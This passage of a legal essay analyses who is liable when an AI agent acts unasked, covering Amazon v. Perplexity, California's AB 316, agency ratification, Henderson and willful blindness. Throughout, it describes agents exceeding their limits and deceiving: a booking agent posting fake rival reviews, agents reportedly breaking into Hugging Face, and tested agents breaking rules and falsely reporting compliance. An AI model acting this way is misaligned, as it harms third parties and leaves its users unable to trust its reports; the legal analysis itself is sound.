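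Lawyers at Ropes & Gray also ask whether the distinction between tool and person will remain valid as agents become more autonomous. The panel's reservation, however, was about how much control the developer has. An agent can escape its user's control without coming under anyone else's. When that happens, the agent's autonomy weakens the argument that the user did the act but doesn't show that the developer did.

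The case is also weak authority on unrequested acts because Perplexity's users asked the assistant to shop on Amazon, and it did. Suppose instead that the guesthouse agent had broken into the rival's booking system. Under the panel's reading, the agent is not a "whoever", and the developer may have had no part in the intrusion. The owner might be the person who gained access, but the statute requires intentional access, and the owner didn't intend any. It's possible that nobody would have violated the statute.

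### The case since August

On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal, Yona reports in *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. The court refused on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), so the panel's ruling stood.

The lawsuit went back to the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on September 21 that Amazon had filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The accusation presumably concerns how much Perplexity's servers do, since the panel's reasoning depended heavily on that. If Amazon proves it, the trial judge could find that the access was Perplexity's without contradicting the Ninth Circuit. *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over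 AI shopping agents gets trial date* (Miller, 2026) reported in May that the trial would begin on September 27, 2027, so a final answer may be a long way off.

The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law, which could be worse for users. The panel had noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Over the same weekend, Amazon blocked Muse, a new assistant from Meta. In a notice quoted by Constantin, it told shoppers that continued access by an unauthorized agent broke its conditions of use, "to which our customers have agreed". The shopper is the party to that contract, and contract claims don't generally require the intent that the hacking statute does, so a customer whose agent went to Amazon unasked could be in breach.

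### California's ban on blaming the AI

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in defense that the AI autonomously caused the harm. Because the bill includes those who "used" AI, it applies to the guesthouse owner as well as the company that sold the agent.

The bill was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had succeeded with this defense, and cited one failed attempt. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

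Business groups objected that the bill might stop defendants from presenting any evidence about an automated system, even if it concerned causation or someone else's fault. In September 2025, the California Legislature responded with amendments that preserved every other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation and foreseeability, along with evidence about the comparative fault of others. Comparative fault lets a court divide responsibility, so the owner could still argue that the developer had sold a badly tested product.

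Barring a defense does not create liability. A plaintiff must still prove every element of a claim, such as a false statement, the required state of mind and a resulting loss, before the defendant needs a defense. Lawyers at Baker Botts therefore say that the statute does not create strict liability, meaning liability without fault or knowledge. An owner who says "I never knew about the reviews" is denying a state of mind that some claims require the rival to prove, rather than blaming the AI.

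The amendments may also have let part of the banned argument back in. A defendant can no longer deny responsibility on the ground that the agent chose the act by itself, but can probably use much the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen that choice. Courts will have to decide how different those arguments are.

### What counts as foreseeable

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may test that argument, since the state alleges that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI was running its own agents for its own purposes, so it is in the position of both user and developer. The ban on blaming the AI may not apply, because the statute refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the plaintiff is California, while the agents broke into Hugging Face.

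Much will depend on how precisely a court describes the danger. Under negligence law, the defendant generally must have been able to foresee the kind of harm that happened, but not the exact sequence of events. California can point out that OpenAI was testing agents on their ability to attack computers, and that its staff had seen forbidden internet access in late May. If the court describes the harm as "agents trained to hack get out and hack someone", it looks foreseeable. OpenAI could answer that unauthorized browsing and messages between agents are very different from hundreds of agents attacking another company, and that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board.

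The guesthouse owner knew far less than OpenAI. The owner had no warning before the complaint, and a small business cannot be expected to follow research on AI agents. But a court would probably ask what a reasonable owner in that position should have known, and the answer will change as such incidents become widely known. An owner who had caught the same agent inventing a discount the month before would have a much weaker argument.

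### Where the tool view runs out

If the agent is a tool, its act counts as the user's, but that doesn't make the act wrongful. Suppose a driver's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a parked van. The driver was using the car, but they weren't negligent unless they did something careless, such as skipping maintenance. The *Restatement* comment on malfunctioning programs supports the same conclusion, since it treats the user like someone with faulty equipment, who isn't always liable.

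The Air Canada decision fits this pattern. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website but based the award on the airline's own failure to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate.

The gap becomes serious when a claim requires knowledge or intent. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that its assistant had no intent beyond the user's directions. If that is true of agents in general, there is no relevant intent behind an unrequested act, because the software has none of its own and the user did not direct the act. For contracts, the user's intention can come from using the machine. That explanation does not work here, because setting a booking agent to work shows an intention to get bookings, not an intention to lie about a competitor.

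Treating every user as if they intended whatever their agent did would be simple, but it would assume the intent that courts are supposed to look for, and it would treat a careful user the same as one who wanted the lies. If lawmakers want users to pay regardless of intent, they can openly adopt strict liability.

### Software as an employee

Vicarious liability does not depend on the employer's state of mind. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862 that closely resembles the guesthouse one, a bus driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival company's bus and overturned it. His employer had given its drivers printed instructions not to obstruct other buses, but the judges upheld the verdict against the company because the driver had been doing its work and acting in its interest when he disobeyed.

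US law is similar. Under section 7.07 of the *Restatement*, an employee's act is outside the scope of employment when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. A desk clerk who wrote 40 false reviews to increase bookings would still be serving the guesthouse, so the owner would be liable even if they had forbidden fake reviews and didn't know about these. By definition, an unrequested act advances the principal's goal, so nearly all such acts would be within the scope of employment if an employee did them.

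Vicarious liability is difficult to apply to an AI agent because it makes an employer liable for a wrong that an employee has committed. The clerk commits a wrong by lying, which breaks a legal duty owed to other people. Software has no legal duties to break, so there is no wrong for which the user could be made liable.

The obstacle to holding a user liable for an AI agent's act is that the agent has no legal duty to break, not that it can't be sued or has no money. In *Schubert v. August Schubert Wagon Company* (1928), New York's highest court let a woman recover from her husband's employer after the husband injured her by driving carelessly, although the law at that time barred her from suing him. He had still broken a duty, and her inability to sue him did not protect his employer.

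### Giving software legal duties

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that the law should impose duties on AI agents themselves, which would close this gap. Their main aim is to have agents designed to refuse illegal orders, but the duties would also mean that an agent could commit a wrong for which its user could be vicariously liable. Agents could have these duties without having rights, such as the right to own property or vote. They cite the company as an earlier case in which the law recognized a new kind of actor, and argue that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal texts well enough to follow them.

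Experiments by Lee and colleagues give this some support. Most of the agents that broke a rule in a document had written the rule down first. A court could find from such a record that, at least in a practical sense, the agent had the relevant information and acted against it.

One objection is that a duty means little if nobody can enforce it against whoever owes it, and nobody can usefully punish software. This objection seems weaker here because the purpose is to make the user pay, and the user can. Another objection is that blaming the machine could protect the people behind it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in *Of, for, and by the people* (2017) that making AI systems legal persons could create a liability shield. O'Keefe and colleagues avoid the worst of this by giving agents no assets or rights, though a user could still try to persuade a jury that the agent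 was really to blame.

The harder objection is that some claims depend on the agent's state of mind. A fraud claim against the clerk requires proof that the clerk knew the statement was false. A court applying the same rule to software must decide what it means for software to know something, and a model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain why it acted. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, 2024) proposes avoiding this inquiry by judging AI programs by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and holding the people and companies that use them responsible.

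Their approach suggests a simpler fix than creating new duties for machines. A legislature could make users liable for an agent's act whenever an employer would be liable for the same act by a human employee. Courts would then judge the agent's conduct as if a person had done it, a comparison they already know how to make. The guesthouse owner would be in the same position as the bus company, and no one would have to decide whether software can owe a duty. But this would be a new rule, and courts may hesitate to adopt it without a statute.

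### Whether the owner is already liable

The answer for the guesthouse depends on what the rival sues for. Its best claim is probably false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal statute that lets a business sue a competitor for misrepresenting its services in commercial advertising. The rival does not have to show that the owner meant to deceive anyone. If a court accepts the tool view and agrees that fake guest reviews count as advertising, the owner is liable from the day the agent posted them. The rival can win without relying on the owner's silence in week three, though that silence might affect how much the owner has to pay.

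A negligence claim against the owner would probably be difficult because the rival lost only money, and US courts are generally reluctant to let strangers recover purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The rival could argue that the owner was careless to give the agent a vague goal and never open the log. The claim would be much stronger if the agent had caused physical damage, such as flooding the rival's kitchen.

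The two views treat trade libel, the tort of harming a business with false statements about what it sells, differently. The tort generally requires that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Under the tool view, the owner published the reviews but did not know they existed when they appeared. Under the agent view, the rival could rely on the information in the agent's records, much as it could rely on a lying clerk's knowledge, but only if a court or legislature first overcomes the problem that software owes no duties. California's ban on blaming the AI does not change either result, because the owner's defense would be their own ignorance. Under existing law, the rival will probably have to rely on what the owner did after the complaint to win this claim.

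## How later approval makes an act the principal's own

To win on trade libel, the rival will probably have to show that the owner ratified the reviews. Section 4.01 of the *Restatement* defines ratification as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", and section 4.02 makes it retroactive. If the owner ratifies the reviews in week three, the rival can claim for all its losses since the agent posted them, not just those after the complaint.

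The usual examples of ratification are contracts. For instance, an agent buys a painting for more than the principal allowed, and the principal decides to keep it and pay. In *Ratification*, Deborah DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see whether a deal turns out well before accepting it. DeMott, who was in charge of drafting the *Restatement* as its Reporter, describes the doctrine as a compromise between holding principals only to what they agreed to and being fair to the outsiders they deal with. In the US, outsiders are nearly always the ones who rely on ratification, often to make an employer pay for an employee's tort.

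### An act on the principal's behalf

Under section 4.03, a person can ratify an act only if whoever did it "acted or purported to act as an agent on the person's behalf", so profiting from the act isn't enough. In the Ninth Circuit's *Kristensen v. Credit Payment Services Inc.* (2018), Flemming Kristensen had received an unwanted text message offering loans. The message violated the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls and texts to cell phones. Its sender, AC Referral, found potential borrowers for a marketing company, Click Media, which supplied them to three payday lenders through another company. AC Referral had never heard of the lenders and didn't claim to represent them, so the court held that the lenders could not have ratified its messages.

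Whether an employer can ratify an act can also depend on the actor's purpose. The Fifth Circuit (1998), applying Mississippi law, held that an employer could not ratify an assault by an employee who had acted purely for himself. An unrequested act differs because, by definition, it advances the principal's goal.

The guesthouse agent clearly posted the reviews to get bookings for the owner. But it posed as a series of strangers and never claimed to represent anybody, since a fake review works only if readers don't know who is behind it. The *Restatement* covers this because it requires only that the agent "acted" for the owner. DeMott explains that the previous edition required the actor to purport to act for someone, and that the third edition dropped this requirement so that a hidden principal could choose to ratify. English law still requires the actor to purport to act for someone.

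The Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 3710. Ratification* (2025), also requires the plaintiff to prove that the agent purported to act for the defendant. A California owner could therefore argue that nobody can ratify a review whose author posed as someone unconnected to the owner. The notes to the instruction advise judges to omit this requirement when a plaintiff accuses an employer of ratifying an employee's tort. The argument might therefore succeed for reviews written by software, even though it might fail for the same reviews written by a desk clerk.

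### Knowledge of the material facts

Under Section 4.06, a ratification does not bind principals who did not know the material facts and were unaware that they did not know them. For the first three weeks, the owner sees that bookings are up and keeps the money but doesn't know that the reviews exist, so the owner does not ratify anything.

The principal must also consent to a specific act. DeMott's example is *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case in which a lawyer settled a client's injury claim for $25,000 without permission and took the money. The client recovered the same amount from a state bar fund for such victims. The insurer that had paid the lawyer then argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping the fund's payment. The court would not decide that without more fact-finding, because the client's paperwork with the fund did not indicate that taking the money would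 ratify the settlement.

The exception is a principal who knows that they lack the facts but ratifies anyway, which courts call willful ignorance. According to an official comment, a court can infer this choice if the principal knew something that would have led a reasonable person to investigate, but ratified without doing so. Willful blindness in criminal law requires more. The Ninth Circuit retold two of the *Restatement*'s illustrations in *Kristensen*. In one, a principal knows that the chandelier its agent bought came out of an old building, but approves the purchase without inspecting it, taking the risk that it needs expensive rewiring. In the other, a customer writes that it is increasing its order because of a new return policy and better products. The principal knows that neither exists but accepts the order, taking the risk that the agent lied to get it.

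The guesthouse owner might get a similar clue before the rival complains, such as a guest mentioning at check-in that they nearly booked the other place until they read about the bedbugs. Without such a clue, an unread log is probably not enough. Click Media's contract with AC Referral allowed marketing by text message and required AC Referral to obey the TCPA. Kristensen argued that this should have prompted Click Media to check, but the court held that knowing an agent is engaged in "commonplace marketing" is not a red flag.

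After the complaint, the owner knows what the rival accuses them of and that reading the log would probably settle the matter within minutes. If they don't read it, they know exactly which fact they are missing.

The owner's lawyer might cite a footnote in *Kristensen* to argue that the complaint came too late to matter. Click Media had contacted AC Referral twice about allegedly unlawful messages, but the court disregarded both contacts because they came after the period the lawsuit covered. That is a strange reason in a ratification case, since people can ratify an act only after it happens. The footnote probably reflects how Kristensen framed his class action, and is weak support for a general rule that later knowledge doesn't count.

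### The whole act, and in time

Under section 4.07, a principal must ratify all of an act or none of it. They cannot accept a sale and disown the lie the agent told to get it. A California court, which the Judicial Council quotes, likewise said that a principal who takes the benefits of an agent's deal must also bear its burdens.

The rule helps the rival less than it seems to. The owner had already authorized the agent to take bookings, so the bookings need no ratification. The person who can complain about a lie told to make a sale is normally the buyer, here a guest who chose the guesthouse because of a fake review. The rival was not a party to any booking, so it has to show that the owner ratified the reviews themselves. The owner's acceptance of the guests they brought in is only evidence of that.

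Section 4.05 limits when a principal can ratify, mainly to protect outsiders. In the US, someone who made a deal with an unauthorized agent can withdraw until the principal ratifies it. The guesthouse owner can't use this rule against the rival, who wants to prove that the owner ratified.

How quickly the owner must object matters more. In *King v. Rea* (1889), the Colorado Supreme Court quoted a rule for deals that might end in profit or loss. The principal must disown such a deal within a reasonable time after learning of it. Otherwise they could wait for the result and keep only the profitable deals. The owner has a similar reason to delay, because the reviews bring in guests for as long as they stay up.

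### Praise, silence and kept money

Principals rarely announce that they are ratifying a tort, so most disputes are about tacit ratification. The simplest form is praise. In one of the *Restatement*'s illustrations, which the Ninth Circuit relied on in *Henderson v. United Student Aid Funds* (2019), a used car dealer's salesperson, who has no authority to make public statements, defames a competitor on television. The dealer ratifies the defamation by congratulating the salesperson on the appearance, even without mentioning the competitor.

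A guesthouse owner who read the reviews in week two and replied "love these" would be in much the same position as the dealer. The position would be different for an owner who looked at the bookings chart and replied "whatever you're doing, keep it up", because they hadn't approved anything in particular. That reply would be much harder to explain if the owner sent it after the complaint.

Silence is more ambiguous. Under another comment to section 4.01, a failure to object can amount to approval when the agent is likely to understand it that way. But the drafters thought inaction alone was unlikely to ratify a single act, because an employer may have various reasons for not firing or reprimanding an employee. Ratification is more likely if the employer knows of ongoing misconduct and lets it continue.

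A federal judge in the Eastern District of Texas quoted this guidance in *Smith et al v. Michels Corporation* (2014). A truck driver had blocked a highway at night while backing up, and a motorist died in the resulting collision. The company took the driver off the road but paid him for another year, at 60 hours a week, to do nothing. The judge said a jury could view the paid year off as approval, although just keeping him employed would not have been enough, since he was no longer driving. He also quoted the Fifth Circuit's four-part test for employers that merely keep an employee, under which a company ratifies the employee's acts if it knows about them, recognizes that they will continue, does nothing to prevent them, and keeps the employee anyway.

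After the complaint, the guesthouse owner leaves the agent running with the same goal and access. A court might well find that this meets the test, although the owner could deny recognizing that the agent would post more reviews. In *Baufield v. Safelite Glass Corp.* (1993), the District of Minnesota described *Tennant*, a case involving a similar wrong against a competitor. An employee repeatedly and illegally took the competitor's confidential information. The managers knew and did not repudiate it, and the *Tennant* court found ratification.

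The owner did not answer the rival's complaint either. In *Thayer v. White*, an old Massachusetts case, sellers wrote to a father that they had sold goods on his credit to his son, who claimed to be his agent. The father didn't answer. The trial judge told the jury that he was liable if he had deliberately kept quiet so that the sellers would think he agreed. In *Smith v. Fletcher*, an 1899 Minnesota case, the court based ratification by mere silence on estoppel, which stops people from going back on an impression they have given when that would be unfair to others. The rival can't make that argument, because it did nothing in reliance on the owner's silence. The unanswered complaint helps the rival mainly as proof of what the owner knew.

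The third kind of evidence is the money. A person can ratify an act by keeping its benefits, if they know the material facts. DeMott cautions that the principal may have an independent claim to the benefit, as the owner does here because the guests paid for rooms they used. It may also be too late to return the benefit. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Martin v. Hickman* (1897), a principal resold property before learning that an agent had bought it without authority. Keeping the advantage did not amount to ratification, because the principal could no longer undo the purchase.

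Money is easier to return than resold property, so the owner can't rely heavily on that case. Still, the income from before the complaint is fairly weak evidence of assent. The income from after it is much stronger evidence, because the owner knows about the accusation and leaves the reviews up while they continue to attract guests.

### *Henderson*: the audits and the payments

Shyriaa Henderson took out a federally backed student loan and stopped paying when she ran into financial difficulty. Five debt collection companies then started calling her. By her account, from 2009 they called every 30 to 40 minutes on a number she had not given her lender. She believed they had found it by "skip tracing" (searching databases or asking relatives for a debtor's other phone numbers) and were dialing it by machine. Each practice is lawful by itself, but together they violate the TCPA because the borrower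 hasn't agreed to automated calls on that number.

Henderson sued USA Funds, which owned her debt, along with the loan servicer Navient and the debt collectors. The claims against Navient and the collectors failed for lack of jurisdiction, leaving only USA Funds. USA Funds had no contract with the collectors, but it had hired Navient, which had hired them, and the collectors kept the payments coming in.

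USA Funds could see Navient's daily, weekly and monthly reports on the collectors, and it read the collectors' calling notes when a problem came up. It also audited the collectors every year. According to the majority, the audits in 2000, 2009 and 2010 found calls to numbers that borrowers had not agreed to. USA Funds noted "improper collection practices" and recommended corrective action. Navient kept using the same collectors, and USA Funds did not object. USA Funds also knew that borrowers had sued some of the collectors over their calls.

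The trial judge granted summary judgment to USA Funds, ruling for it without a trial on the ground that no reasonable jury could find against it. The Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Writing for the majority, Judge Dorothy Nelson first distinguished *Kristensen*. These collectors had told borrowers that they were calling about USA Funds' loans, and they negotiated and took payments on its behalf. A jury could therefore find that they had purported to be its agents, even if no agency relationship existed when they called.

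The majority then gave two ways USA Funds might have known enough to ratify. The first was actual knowledge, which a jury can infer from circumstances. USA Funds knew that automated dialing and skip tracing were used throughout debt collection, and its audits suggested that its collectors might be combining them. It took the payments and left the collectors in place, so the collectors were likely to conclude that it approved.

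The other was willful ignorance. The majority thought that even if USA Funds did not know about the violations, the audits and its knowledge of the industry should have led it to investigate. The judges also suspected that USA Funds had set up the chain of companies to avoid knowing. They pointed out that its directions were "general and open-ended", that it set no performance or operational standards, and that it forwarded complaints about the collectors to Navient.

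An instruction to "increase bookings" is also general and open-ended, but AI agents are designed to take vague goals, and many people give them such goals. A small business owner also has less reason to expect lawbreaking than a company that owns billions of dollars in student debt. The complaint and the unopened log would therefore give the rival better evidence of willful ignorance than the instruction would.

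### Judge Bybee's objection

Judge Jay Bybee, dissenting, thought the audits showed disapproval. When USA Funds found improper calls, it reported them to Navient and asked for a correction, and Navient sometimes withheld a collector's payment or suspended the collector. USA Funds had not hired the collectors, so it could not fire them. There was also no evidence that the collectors had taken its silence as approval, since Henderson's lawyers had not questioned any of them under oath.

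He also doubted that the audits had found what the majority said. A USA Funds manager testified that the 2010 audit had noted an "incorrect phone number" and that the 2000 audit had found repeated calls to a number not associated with the borrower. Both findings could have referred to wrong numbers, and neither mentioned automated dialing. Skip tracing gave little reason for suspicion either, because federal regulations require lenders to use it when they lose track of a borrower.

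Bybee thought the majority was holding USA Funds responsible for what everyone knew about the industry, even though USA Funds had tried to fix the problems it found. "That is not a theory of ratification—it is strict liability," he wrote. He conceded that USA Funds may have arranged things to shield itself from the "dark underbelly" of debt collection, but he believed regulators or Congress should deal with that.

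Bybee's argument is persuasive on actual knowledge, because a wrong number in an audit is poor evidence that USA Funds knew its collectors were combining two lawful practices. The majority's argument is stronger on willful ignorance. USA Funds had the audit findings, knew about the lawsuits, and could easily have asked how the collectors were dialing. But it also asked Navient to correct the problem, which weighs against finding that it approved.

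His warning about industry knowledge matters for AI agents because published tests show that many of them break rules to reach a goal. If the tests alone put users on notice, anyone who had read about them would risk ratifying whatever their agent did just by keeping the results. *Kristensen* points against going that far, and even the *Henderson* majority relied on audits of the particular collectors as well as on industry knowledge.

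The majority in *Henderson* decided only that a reasonable jury could find ratification, viewing the evidence in the light most favorable to Henderson, and sent the case back for further proceedings. Lawyers sometimes cite the case as though USA Funds had lost. In May 2019 the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear the appeal, although Bybee voted to rehear it, and amended one paragraph of the opinion without changing the reasoning about knowledge. USA Funds had cited an earlier decision, *Batzel v. Smith*, to argue that a person can ratify only the acts of someone who was already their agent. In the new paragraph, the court explained that *Batzel* applied California law, which is distinct from the federal common law that governs the TCPA.

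The rival's trade libel claim arises under state law, so a court would apply its own state's version of ratification. It might find *Henderson* helpful but would not have to follow it.

### What a jury would hear

A juror might never learn about willful ignorance, because the Ninth Circuit's own model instruction for civil trials, *4.7 Ratification* (2025), makes a principal liable only if they made "a conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts while having "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events." Read literally, this would protect USA Funds unless Henderson proved actual knowledge, and it would protect a guesthouse owner who deliberately avoided opening the log. It also leaves little room for ratification by silence.

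The instruction's supporting comment cites cases from 1963 and 1974 but not *Henderson*, even though the most recent revision was in March 2025. Trial judges must follow the circuit's published opinions, but model instructions aren't binding, so a plaintiff with evidence of willful ignorance should ask the judge for different wording. A busy judge may well start with the model instruction, and a plaintiff who doesn't object could lose a case that *Henderson* would have allowed.

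California's instruction also requires that the defendant learned of the conduct and "all of the material facts", although the jury can infer approval if the defendant then voluntarily kept the benefits. The rule is tougher for employers. In *Ventura v. ABM Industries* (2012), which the Judicial Council quotes, a California appeals court said that courts generally apply the doctrine to employers that ignore an accusation that one of their staff committed an intentional tort, such as assault. Failing to fire the employee can also be evidence of approval. The employer argued that a disputed allegation is not actual knowledge, but the court found no error in a jury instruction that omitted this point.

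*Ventura* would help the rival a great deal if courts extended it to AI agents. Under that rule, an employer that doubts an accusation still risks ratifying the tort by not investigating, and the owner could investigate more easily than most employers. But the rule has limits. The law firm Horvitz & Levy describes a later California case about punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. The appeals court found insufficient evidence of ratification because the plaintiff had shown only that the employer did not fire the alleged harasser or send him to training after the lawsuit began.

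### How a principal repudiates

A principal can avoid ratifying an act by repudiating it. The best example is the Fourth Circuit's *Janet Hodgin v. UTC Fire & Security Americas* (2018), another TCPA case, which involved two manufacturers of home security systems. Independent sellers had allegedly made recorded calls and called people on the national Do-Not-Call Registry to sell the manufacturers' equipment.

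UTC started receiving complaints about one seller in August 2011. It contacted the complainants, passed on their complaints, made the seller's head attend an ethics presentation, and ended the contract in April 2012. Honeywell heard similar complaints about another seller in May and June 2012. It investigated, sent two executives to the seller's headquarters, and warned that the relationship was at risk. The seller blamed the complaints on competitors who it said were impersonating its staff, and hired a compliance consultant. Complaints continued, and Honeywell ended the contract in January 2013.

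The court held that both manufacturers had repudiated the calls, so the plaintiffs had no case for trial. Each manufacturer took about eight months to end its contract, but the delay did not matter because both had been acting on the complaints in the meantime. Their mixed motives did not matter either. UTC feared for its reputation and expected to lose the seller's business anyway, while Honeywell was also concerned about the other seller's credit. The *Henderson* majority contrasted these dismissals with the conduct of USA Funds, which had asked Navient to fire collectors for poor performance but not for unlawful calls.

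The guesthouse owner has less excuse than Honeywell for taking eight months, because the owner controls the agent and has its log, while Honeywell was dealing with a separate company that denied everything. Within days, the owner could reply to the rival, read the log, switch off the agent or remove its ability to post, and delete the reviews or ask the review site to do so. Asking the agent whether it did anything wrong is not enough, because the agents that Lee and colleagues tested often falsely reported that they had complied.

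By this standard, MJ Rathbun's operator did a poor job of repudiating the attack on Shambaugh. Telling the agent to "act more professional" expressed mild disapproval, but the operator left the agent running and the post online. The agent's published apology doesn't help much, because a repudiation has to come from the principal.

*Hodgin* does not settle what the guesthouse owner should do about the $12,000. The manufacturers received nothing directly from the sellers' customers, and the plaintiffs had no evidence that the illegal calls had increased sales. The owner's gain is more direct. An owner who deletes the reviews and apologizes but keeps the money can argue that it was payment for rooms and that they disowned the reviews in every other way. That is a reasonable argument, but California's instruction still lets a jury infer that the owner approved of the reviews. It would be safer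 to offer the rival the money, or to set it aside until a court decides or the parties agree who should have it.

Repudiation prevents ratification but does not undo the original act, so the rival could still sue for false advertising.

### Can anyone ratify what software did?

All these cases involve people or companies, and the rival's argument could fail simply because an AI agent is neither. In April 2026, lawyers at Venable wrote in *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* that US courts had not definitively ruled on whether an AI agent's conduct outside its intended limits can bind a company, including through later ratification. They still warned that an agent's acts may bind a company that accepts them or leaves them unchallenged.

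The best argument against ratification comes from the definition of agency in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), which requires two persons. Daniel Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency law, writes that a machine or computer program "cannot be an agent", even when it serves as an intermediary. If so, it is hard to see how software could have "acted or purported to act as an agent" under section 4.03, and *Kristensen* holds that there is nothing to ratify unless that requirement is met. Ratification also requires an act "done by another". If the AI agent is a tool, its act is not done by another and cannot be ratified.

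A principal's silence is also harder to treat as assent when the agent is software. The drafters treated silence as assent when an agent would be likely to understand it that way, but software may not understand anything from it. The agents in Vaid's experiments did respond to something like approval, but they had seen an explicit mark that a cheat was accepted, whereas an agent that posts reviews and goes on to its next task does not wait to find out whether its principal objects.

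Much of the doctrine, however, concerns the principal's conduct and has little to do with the agent's state of mind. In *Ratification, Constructive Consent, and the US Supreme Court*, Harris (2024) studied 15 Supreme Court cases on ratified contracts. He concludes that courts can justifiably attribute an agent's act to a principal who, knowing the material facts, approved it, tried to take advantage of it, or waited too long to object. DeMott notes that in US and English law a ratification can be effective even if the principal tells neither the agent nor the third party. Courts will also let a principal ratify the act of someone who was never their agent, if that person claimed to be.

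Ratification might even solve the problem that software has no legal duties to break. Under section 7.04 of the *Restatement*, a principal can be liable for ratified conduct that would have been a tort had they done it themselves, even if the agent committed no tort. If the owner had knowingly posted 40 lies about the rival, that would have been trade libel. The rival would still have to persuade a court to treat what the owner learned in week three as if they had known it in week one, and a cautious judge might refuse.

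The argument for ratification is more convincing as policy. It would be odd if a dealer became liable by congratulating a salesperson, while an owner who read 40 lies and told the software "great work" did not. But ratification would require a court to stretch the word "agent", and many judges would prefer to leave that to a legislature. The argument is strongest where the owner praised the reviews or knowingly left them up to bring in more money, since that conduct shows approval. If the owner merely said nothing to the agent, the argument is at its weakest, because nobody was there to infer anything from the silence.

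## What the principal must have known

Whether the owner ratified the reviews depends heavily on what they knew about them, which the law judges by several standards. Actual knowledge is the hardest to prove, followed by willful blindness, recklessness and constructive knowledge. An owner who has read the reviews in the log has actual knowledge. A willfully blind owner thinks it highly probable that the agent has posted something false and deliberately avoids confirming it. A reckless owner knows of a substantial and unjustified risk that the agent has done so and carries on anyway. An owner with constructive knowledge may suspect nothing, but a reasonably careful person in their position would have found out.

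The knowledge required depends on the claim. Trade libel requires knowledge or recklessness, while many criminal statutes require knowledge but accept willful blindness instead. For negligence, it is enough that the principal should have known. Ratification requires knowledge or willful ignorance, which is easier to prove than willful blindness.

### The car from Tijuana

The best-known American case on willful blindness is the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Jewell* (1976). Jewell and a friend testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered to sell them marijuana, then offered $100 for driving a car to Los Angeles. The friend refused because it "didn't sound right", but Jewell accepted. According to a federal agent, Jewell said he had thought there was probably something illegal in the car, so he checked the glove box, under the front seat and the trunk. He saw a space in the trunk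 but did not investigate it, and it turned out to be a secret compartment containing 110 pounds of marijuana.

The drug statutes applied only to people who acted "knowingly". The trial judge told the jury that it could convict Jewell even if he was not actually aware of the marijuana, provided his ignorance was entirely the result of a conscious purpose to avoid the truth. The appeals court upheld the conviction nine to four. The majority thought that deliberate ignorance was as culpable as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are not certain of. It also worried that drug traffickers "would make the most of" a defense of ignorance.

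The majority relied on section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962. Under that section, a person knows a fact if they are aware of "a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe that it does not exist. The person need not have tried to avoid the truth. According to an official comment, the section covers existing facts but not the future results of a person's conduct. The owner could therefore "know" in week three about reviews that were already online, but being aware on day one that the agent was highly likely to write some would not count as knowledge.

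Anthony Kennedy, then a circuit judge, objected in dissent that the jury instruction had left out both the high-probability requirement and the exception for honest belief. He gave the example of a child whose mother hands them a gift-wrapped package in Mexico. The child might decide to take it home without finding out what is inside, but has done nothing wrong without reason to think it contains drugs. The majority conceded in a footnote that the trial judge should have explained both points more directly. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction for criminal trials, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, includes both and bars jurors from finding knowledge if the defendant was "simply negligent, careless, or foolish."

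### The copied deep fryer

The Supreme Court extended willful blindness to a civil patent case in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011, reproduced on FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought a deep fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. The fryer had no US patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that it had copied SEB's design. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to Sunbeam, an American company.

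Pentalpha was liable for encouraging Sunbeam's infringement only if it knew about the patent, and it said it had not known until SEB sued Sunbeam. The Court held that a defendant is willfully blind if they subjectively believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it. A jury could find both here. Justice Samuel Alito could see no reason for withholding information from the lawyer except "to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

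The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court thought this too loose, because a known risk can be well short of a high probability and indifference takes no active effort. Requiring active effort would help an owner who simply never opened the log. But one of the appeals court decisions that Alito cited as agreeing with his test was about a defendant who "intentionally failed to investigate". So it is unclear how much a person has to do to avoid the truth, and a court might treat a deliberate decision not to look as enough.

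### Blindness and ignorance compared

Willful blindness sounds much like agency law's willful ignorance, but the tests are different.

| | Willful blindness | Willful ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| What the person must suspect | A high probability that the fact exists | No fixed level; they must be aware that they lack material facts |
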